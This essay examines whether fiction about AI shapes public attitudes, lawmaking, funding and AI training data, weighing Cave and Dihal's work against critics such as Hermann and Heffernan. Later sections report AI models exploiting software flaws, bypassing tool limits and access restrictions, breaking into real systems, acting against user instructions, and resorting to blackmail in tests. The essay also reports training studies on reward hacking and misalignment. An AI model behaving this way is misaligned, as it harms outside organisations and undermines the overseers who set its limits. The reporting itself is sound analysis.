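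If stories shape attitudes, people in Japan should be warmer towards robots. Cave and colleagues report that people in Japan and South Korea are much more positive about AI as a friend. But there are other possible explanations for Japanese attitudes. One is the ageing population, which Dihal herself mentions. Nearly three in ten people in Japan are over 65. Large Japanese firms have also traditionally moved workers to other jobs instead of dismissing them, which made factory robots less of a threat. Either fact could produce today's attitudes without Astro Boy's influence, although neither explains Astro Boy himself, who appeared when the population was young.

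South Korea is ageing fast too, and its factories use more robots per worker than those of any other country, which supports the economic explanation. But Korean children have also grown up with Japanese cartoons, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of economics from that of fiction.

The difference in attitudes may itself be smaller than people think. In 2007 Christoph Bartneck and colleagues published a survey of 467 people in seven countries on negative attitudes to robots. The Japanese were less positive than is commonly supposed, and the Americans were the most positive of all. The participants came from universities and from online communities for owners of Aibo, Sony's robot dog, so they did not represent their countries. Still, if films like *The Terminator* turned people against robots, the Americans should not have been the most positive. A fairer test of Dihal's idea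 would compare people in Japan of similar age, income and work who grew up with different amounts of robot fiction.

### Two parliamentary texts

The UK and European parliaments have both produced texts on AI policy that refer to fiction. In April 2018 the House of Lords committee on AI warned in *AI in the UK: ready, willing and able?* that popular culture's picture of AI is far from the more mundane reality. It described many current hopes and fears about AI as "out of kilter with reality", a phrase that Cave and colleagues quote.

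The Lords' warning is not fully independent of Dihal's project. According to the University of Cambridge feature, the Leverhulme Centre had sent the committee written evidence in December 2017. Cave and colleagues then opened "Scary Robots" with the committee's warning, and the Royal Society team cited the same report. All of them may be right, but they had been in touch with each other, so their claims should not count as separate findings.

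The committee advised against blanket rules for AI and proposed a voluntary code of five principles, so frightening stories did not push it into heavy regulation. One principle, that nobody should give AI the autonomous power to hurt, destroy or deceive people, sounds rather like Asimov's First Law. But it also sounds like the campaign against autonomous weapons, which had reached the United Nations by then, so the resemblance alone can't show whether the principle came from fiction or from the campaign.

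The European Parliament's February 2017 resolution on civil law rules for robotics opens with references to Frankenstein's monster, the myth of Pygmalion, the Golem of Prague and Čapek's robot. A later passage applies Asimov's Laws to the designers, producers and operators of robots rather than to the robots themselves, on the ground that nobody can convert the Laws into machine code.

Fiction may more plausibly have influenced the resolution's request that the European Commission consider a special legal status, as "electronic persons", for the most sophisticated autonomous robots. More than 150 experts objected in a 2018 open letter, partly on the grounds that science fiction had distorted the Parliament's view of robots. The resolution's stated reason is that if a machine that learns from experience injures someone, it may be hard to say which human being should pay. Companies are already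 legal persons, so lawyers could have thought of extending the idea to robots without drawing on fiction.

The resolution was not binding, the Commission never proposed electronic personhood, and in 2020 the Parliament itself turned against legal personality for AI. The Lords' report contains a warning about fiction and the resolution contains references to it, but neither shows that fiction changed a rule. The best case for Dihal is that stories made electronic personhood easier to imagine and so helped put it on the agenda. To establish that, someone would have to read the drafts and interview the members and staff who wrote them.

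Scholars have written more about shared visions of the future in general. *The Stories We Govern By* (2025) describes a study in which Bakiner read 302 responses to the draft of the European Union's AI Act and found competing visions. Companies, campaigners and other groups framed their concerns differently. The finding does not establish whether any of those visions came from a film.

### Money and its other causes

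There is even less evidence about funders. Nobody seems to have studied how a grant panel, a ministry or an investment committee used a story when deciding what to fund. The only evidence is the founders' testimony and the general observation that hype attracts money.

The timing of AI spending counts against strong claims about fiction's influence. Stories about intelligent machines have been plentiful since the 1950s, while spending on AI has boomed and collapsed more than once. It rose sharply after neural networks began to win image-recognition contests in 2012, and again after OpenAI released ChatGPT in 2022. A roughly constant supply of fiction cannot by itself explain those swings. New technical results and the prospect of profit can, and both can influence investors who have never read a science fiction novel.

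Governments are also motivated by rivalry with one another. China announced in 2017 that it meant to lead the world in AI by 2030, and since 2022 the United States has restricted exports of advanced chips to China on grounds of national security. Stories play a part here too, but they are non-fictional ones that officials write about their own countries. *The Stories We Govern By* also summarises research by Bareis and Katzenbach, who examined AI policy documents from China, the United States, France and Germany. They argue that the visions in these documents make it hard for governments to change course, because governments must then show returns on their investments and keep their promises.

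Fiction can influence funding more when people commit money before anyone can estimate a return. Musk's early support for OpenAI, which began as a non-profit, fits that description better than the billions that later came from companies expecting to sell something. Dihal's claim about funding is therefore more plausible for a few early decisions by individuals than for most current spending.

### Stories as training data

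Dillon raised a different route in the University of Cambridge feature: stories can enter the data from which AI systems learn. Language models train on enormous collections of text, including fiction about AI and discussion of its dangers. In January 2025 an Anthropic team found that training a model on documents about reward hacking, in which an AI system exploits flaws in the way its work is scored, made the model more likely to do it. For *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), Tice, Radmard and colleagues trained models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on varying amounts of text about AI behaving well or badly. Extra documents about misbehaving AI made the models misbehave more, while extra documents about well-behaved AI cut their misalignment score from 45% to 9%. Later training weakened these effects but did not remove them. Both teams used synthetic documents, so the experiments do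 not measure how much existing novels and film scripts contribute. Unlike the research on people, they are controlled comparisons in which only the text changed. But they tested models, so they do not support Dihal's claim that stories sway the people who build, fund and regulate AI.

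## Whether the stories mislead or are misread

Cave and Dihal wrote in 2019 that narratives about intelligent machines "should broadly reflect the actual state and possibilities of the technology". Isabella Hermann, a political scientist in Berlin who specialises in science fiction, thinks fiction should not be held to this standard. She argued this in *Beware of fictional AI narratives* (2020), a one-page reply to them in the same journal, and at greater length in *Artificial intelligence in fiction* (2021). She accepts the standard for science communication, which is supposed to inform people. Novels and films have a different purpose, and in her view problems arise when people treat them as forecasts.

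### Machines as characters and metaphors

Hermann starts from the point that writers invent whatever kind of machine their drama needs, whether or not an engineer could build anything like it. A fictional AI can be an enemy, a victim or a hero, with any abilities the plot requires. In most films, either a machine with a body tries to become more human or a vast computer system tries to rule people.

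Machines in these stories often stand for something else as well. Hermann, following another writer, reads HAL 9000 as representing organisations that cannot admit their own faults and blame human error instead. Robots that want acceptance as people represent groups denied equal rights by society. In the film *I, Robot*, a central computer called VIKI decides to sacrifice some humans for the good of the species, which Hermann takes as a criticism of moral reasoning that ignores individuals. Hermann (2024) gives a newer example in *AI, science (fiction) and the need for a human-centric approach in academia*. The 2020 television version of Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World* puts an AI system in charge instead of the novel's human rulers, because AI has become a handy symbol for unaccountable power.

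A literal reading loses all this, and Hermann thinks it also hides the people behind real systems. She calls this "sociotechnical blindness", Deborah Johnson and Mario Verdicchio's term for overlooking those who design, own and operate a machine. The present dangers she lists are scoring, nudging, surveillance, discrimination and exploitation, all things people do to each other with software. Amazon, for instance, had an internal recruiting tool that learned from past hiring data to prefer men. She argues that debates about robot rights similarly draw attention away from the badly paid workers who label data and view violent material so that AI systems can function.

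### *Ex Machina*, read literally and otherwise

Hermann's main example is Alex Garland's film *Ex Machina*. Nathan, who owns a technology company, has secretly built a robot, Ava, and brings in an employee, Caleb, to judge how human she is. Caleb falls in love with her, but she deceives both men and escapes.

Read as a forecast, the film is a warning that a conscious machine may manipulate us to win its freedom. Hermann finds it plausible that a system trained as Nathan trains Ava, on the records of human behaviour that Bluebook has collected, might well learn to manipulate people. She considers the rest close to magic, including Ava's glowing brain, her natural movements, and the lone genius who builds her in a house in the wilderness. Ava looks human because the audience, like Caleb, has to forget that she is a robot.

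Murray Shanahan, who advised Garland, liked that viewers could spend an evening arguing about whether Ava is conscious. Hermann finds such arguments interesting but thinks they don't help locate the risk. She worries about manipulation by programs that people never see and that serve other people's commercial or political interests.

Hermann reads Ex Machina as a story about men in technology. Nathan is a Frankenstein figure whose ego drives his work, and Ava belongs to a tradition going back to Pygmalion, the sculptor of Greek myth whose statue came to life and became his wife. Critics disagree about whether the film attacks sexism or repeats it, since Ava succeeds by behaving as a femme fatale. Hermann thinks that either way the film is about gender in the present, and that we can learn little from it about the future of AI.

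The Royal Society team had counted the same film among the stories that reinforce harmful stereotypes. They pointed out that the man who judges Ava's intelligence is not an expert, and that Nathan picked him because he would be attracted to her. Hermann mostly treats the film as a picture of stereotypes that already exist. The two views differ only slightly, because she too says that developers build sexism into real products, such as voice assistants with female personas.

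The two sides agree on other points. Dihal reads robot uprisings as stories about slavery, the kind of metaphorical reading Hermann recommends. The 2018 report had already explained fiction's humanoid robots by the needs of actors and audiences, and Hermann cites it for that. Both sides want more attention paid to bias and privacy. Part of the disagreement comes from the project's broad definition of a narrative, since Hermann would apply Cave and Dihal's standard to an advertisement. Neither Cave nor Dihal appears to have published a reply to her.

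Dihal says that reading these stories well takes familiarity with the genre and its shared references. Most people who see a robot film lack that familiarity, so her advice is hardest to follow for the people most likely to take the film literally.

### Heffernan on the harm of literal readings

Teresa Heffernan, a Canadian literary scholar, puts the blame more squarely on the AI industry. Heffernan (2023), in *Orga is not Mecha*, argues that people in the field have been taking novels literally since its beginning, and that today's warnings about human extinction come from that mistake. The title uses the words for living beings and machines in Spielberg's *A.I.*

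Heffernan's best evidence is the case of Alan Turing, who she concludes mistook a joke for a prediction. Turing listed Samuel Butler's satirical novel *Erewhon* (1872) in the bibliography of his 1950 paper on machine intelligence. A year later he wrote that we should expect machines to take control "in the way that is mentioned in Samuel Butler's 'Erewhon'". In the novel, a society that fears evolving machines destroys every invention of the previous 271 years, after arguing for several years about whether to spare a device for wringing laundry. Butler said he was making fun of a misused analogy, the application of Darwin's theory to machines.

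The citation shows that Turing had the novel in mind when he wrote, which is better evidence than a founder's later memories of a favourite book. But in the same passage he also gave his own reasons, which were that thinking machines would not die and could sharpen their wits by talking to one another. These could be wrong, but they do not depend on *Erewhon*, and Butler may have supplied only the illustration.

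Heffernan also argues that people who believe in a hostile superintelligence have unconsciously substituted a fear of machines for a fear they cannot face, that of their own share of responsibility for environmental and social damage. This psychological explanation is hard to test, and it would not settle whether the danger is real, since a person can hold a true belief for a bad reason.

Heffernan argues that Cave and Dihal lose the history and culture of each work by sorting 300 of them into four pairs of hopes and fears, and that they hide the difference between fiction and non-fiction by mixing the two. The second criticism is more serious, because the project is about what fiction in particular does. Yet Heffernan agrees with Dihal's main causal claim, because if literal readings of novels are damaging the world, then novels have influenced powerful people a great deal.

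### Fiction as a tool for policy

Other scholars think governments should use more fiction. In *Step Into the Free and Infinite Laboratory of the Mind*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, Ed Finn, who founded the Center for Science and the Imagination at Arizona State University, describes science fiction as an inexpensive way to try out a future before living in it. He repeats the genre's old point that a good story predicts the traffic jam as well as the car. A writer who puts an invention in a character's kitchen has to settle details that a description on paper can leave vague, such as who owns it, who pays for it, whether it needs plugging in and what happens when someone drops food into it.

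He says the purpose is to explore, not to predict. At his centre's workshops, small groups of engineers, social scientists, artists and writers spend a day or two agreeing on a future, such as a city like Phoenix running on renewable energy in 2050. They work out its timeline, people and points of friction, and then each participant writes a story or essay or makes a piece of art. The centre also commissions stories and asks experts to respond. One expert, the legal scholar Ryan Calo, wrote that a story by Paolo Bacigalupi had revealed a connection in robotics law "that had never before occurred to me". This is a single case and does not show that any law changed, but it is a rare record of a story giving an expert a new idea.

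Sarah Dillon, of the Cambridge project, holds a similar view. She and Claire Craig, another of the report's authors, argue in their book *Storylistening* (2021) that policymakers should treat stories as a form of evidence alongside scientific evidence. A story can show a problem from an unfamiliar point of view. It can also model how a society might behave, and readers then need to examine its assumptions as they would those of an economic model.

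Hermann can accept much of this, since she allows that fictional AI may inspire engineers and serve as a thought experiment. She objects to using such fiction to judge what a technology will do. Finn wants stories that are "research-based" and "technically plausible", which brings them closer to assessing technology than Hermann would like.

Existing fiction may also be poor material for informing policy. For *What can science fiction tell us about the future of artificial intelligence*, Hudson, Finn and Wylie (2023) interviewed technologists and writers and led an analysis of almost 100 recent works, hoping to find depictions of AI more useful to policy than the killer robot. Finn reports that it was unclear what the AI systems in those works could do, where they began and ended, and who owned or controlled them.

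Walton, in *Machine Learning in Contemporary Science Fiction*, goes further and suggests science fiction may be an especially bad way to think about AI. According to Walton, recent short stories mostly continue twentieth-century arguments about whether machines can feel or rebel, and few deal with systems that find statistical patterns in data. Hugh Howey's story "Machine Learning" is about robots building a space elevator and moving towards revolt. A plot like that has no obvious place for a biased loan decision or a data centre's energy use, because neither resembles anything a character would do.

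### Malice and the Terminator

Hermann and Heffernan worry that films make AI seem more dangerous than it is, or dangerous in the wrong way. Many people who campaign about catastrophic risk dislike the same films for making a serious danger look silly or malicious. Javorsky made this complaint about the Terminator films, telling Scientific American that real systems have no malevolence, and in fact "no human intent to them whatsoever".

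Campaigners say a capable system could do great harm while pursuing a badly chosen goal, even if it hated no one. The Center for AI Safety, which organised the 2023 statement on extinction risk, lists deception, flawed objectives, drift from original goals and resistance to being shut down as risks. None of these requires malice or a robot body. A reader who has learned from the Terminator to look for malice may see none in a chatbot and conclude that there is nothing to fear.

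The critics expect the opposite reaction. In her 2024 essay, Hermann notes that warnings from AI executives echo the plots of *The Terminator* and *The Matrix*. She adds that people still dispute whether such warnings are partly marketing and a distraction from privacy, copyright and working conditions.

The same film still could frighten one reader and lead another to dismiss the article. An experiment could measure this by giving people identical text with different pictures, but neither side cites one. Both sides agree that the picture shows the wrong cause of danger. They disagree about how much danger remains without that cause, which depends on the machines themselves.

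### "Decades if not centuries away"

Several incidents in 2026 put the Royal Society team's estimate of how far off the stories' subject matter was to the test.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) describes four kinds of behaviour by its Claude models. Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server. It submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have. It worked around restrictions to reach data behind a token or a fee. It also used link-shortening services to get past limits on a web-fetching tool. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic judged the real-world impact to be minimal.

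The company considers earlier incidents more serious. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models broke into other organisations' systems during tests of the models' hacking ability. The evaluators had told the models they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error connected them to the real internet. This error may not fully explain the attacks. When researchers edited one transcript to make it clearer that the targets were real, Claude Mythos 5 still attacked, while acknowledging that real harm was more likely. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the same model took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs of a separate test by the UK's AI Security Institute, which had deliberately switched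 on internet access.

Containment is now routine at OpenAI. Its *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, reports that the company paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited internet access. The company now trains those models without a live connection, and a central system can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

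These events bear on the fear of losing control, which is central to Cave and Dihal's scheme. A machine that ignored the limits its makers had set could pass for a film plot in 2018, but by 2026 incident reports described such behaviour and companies were spending money and time to prevent it. The team's estimate was wrong by a wide margin on this point. The events also weaken Heffernan's claim that fiction stands in for evidence. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* cites a security incident and preliminary test results on a forthcoming model as signs of growing risk, and readers can check this evidence without relying on fiction.

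The events offer much less support for the uprising story. Anthropic found that in the four break-ins the models kept trying to solve the exercise they had been given, sometimes tried to stop, never coordinated with other agents and never hid what they did. None had a humanoid body, and nothing in the incidents suggests hatred of people. The incidents also provide no evidence about obsolescence, alienation or the loss of human identity. That evidence would come from studying jobs, relationships and medicine.

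Javorsky's denial of malice is consistent with all this, but her denial of intent needs qualifying, as does Hermann's statement that machines do not have intentions. Anthropic has also published case studies in which a model acted against a user's instructions on a motivation of its own, such as protecting another model or steering a human colleague. One can describe a system as pursuing an aim without attributing feelings to it, and its behaviour is what matters for safety.

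Hermann's wider point about people still holds. People misconfigured the network, chose to test hacking skills and ran the models without the safeguards included in the released versions. Someone who saw only a rogue machine in these incidents would miss the human decisions that made them possible.

Dihal does not seem to have said publicly since 2023 what she thinks about superintelligence or extinction. A team of seven made the 2018 estimate, and it may not be her view now. The Royal Society has archived the project's web page with a notice that the content may not represent the latest thinking.

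### New stories or better readers

The project's researchers wrote that controlling public narratives is "neither achievable nor desirable". Their main remedy was a wider range of writers, characters and kinds of AI, along with more public discussion. They pointed to less familiar works, such as Lynn Hershman Leeson's film *Conceiving Ada* (1997), in which the AI researcher is a woman and the AI takes the form of a dog and a bird. The Royal Society had argued in a 2017 blog post that stories from underrepresented voices could help policymakers and scientists imagine new opportunities, and that real AI includes systems without bodies, such as those that help doctors detect breast cancer.

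Cave and Dihal's paper *The Whiteness of AI* (2020) gives the fullest argument for changing images of AI. They observe that humanoid robots, virtual assistants, stock pictures, and film and television usually portray AI as white, in colour, ethnicity or both. They offer three interpretations. The first is that the people who create these portrayals are mostly White. The second is that Western culture associates intelligence, professionalism and power with White people, so people give machines with those qualities a White appearance. The third is that a White robot servant allows White audiences to imagine a life of ease with no people of colour in it, even as servants. Cave and Dihal warn that such images could worsen bias and misdirect concern about AI.

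Hermann replies that White casts show whom the film business excludes, and that newer series such as *Westworld* and *Humans* have more diverse robots. She sees this as progress in the film industry that has little to do with technology. Her reply works for casting, but it does not address stock pictures, voice assistants or real robots, which are not dramas and which her own standard for science communication would cover. In their 2023 guide, *Better Images of AI*, Dihal and Tania Duarte of the non-profit We and AI discourage picture editors from using humanoid robots and glowing brains.

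Hermann thinks novelists may invent any machine they like, but nobody should consult their fiction to find out what AI can do, and science communicators should avoid the genre's clichés. This directly conflicts with the project's 2018 report, which recommended using well-known stories to introduce the real science and cited a series of short documentaries by Beth Singler as an example. Hermann criticises the last film in that series, *Ghost in the Machine*, made with the Leverhulme Centre. It combines expert interviews with a fictional plot in which a child actor plays an AI that tries to talk its way out of a laboratory. She asks what a factual film gains from this plot, since it suggests a machine with a mind of its own and obscures the people who made the machine.

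The Future of Life Institute pays for different stories. It runs a competition for teams who design futures with friendly AI and has helped set up a prize for television scripts. The script that won the first round is about a murder in a near-utopian town where AI serves everyone equally, so its plot still depends on a crime.

More cheerful stories are not necessarily more accurate. The Royal Society announced the 2018 report by saying that AI's image must diversify "to secure public confidence in the potential of the technology". That aim conflicts with helping people judge the technology well whenever a system deserves less confidence than people have in it. Heffernan and Walton, who think the industry does serious damage, would have reason to object to that aim.

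Hermann's advice does not address one problem, because the problem does not depend on how people read. Gulf News' *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says* reports that Anthropic believes Claude resorted to blackmail in tests because its training text included internet material portraying AI as evil and keen to preserve itself. Anthropic says newer models no longer do this. The material may not have been fiction, and the explanation is the company's own. But the explanation is consistent with the training experiments by Tice, Radmard and colleagues. It also gives a practical reason for the hope, in the University of Cambridge feature, that more varied stories would improve AI systems, since stories about well-behaved machines might help as training text even if no person read them.
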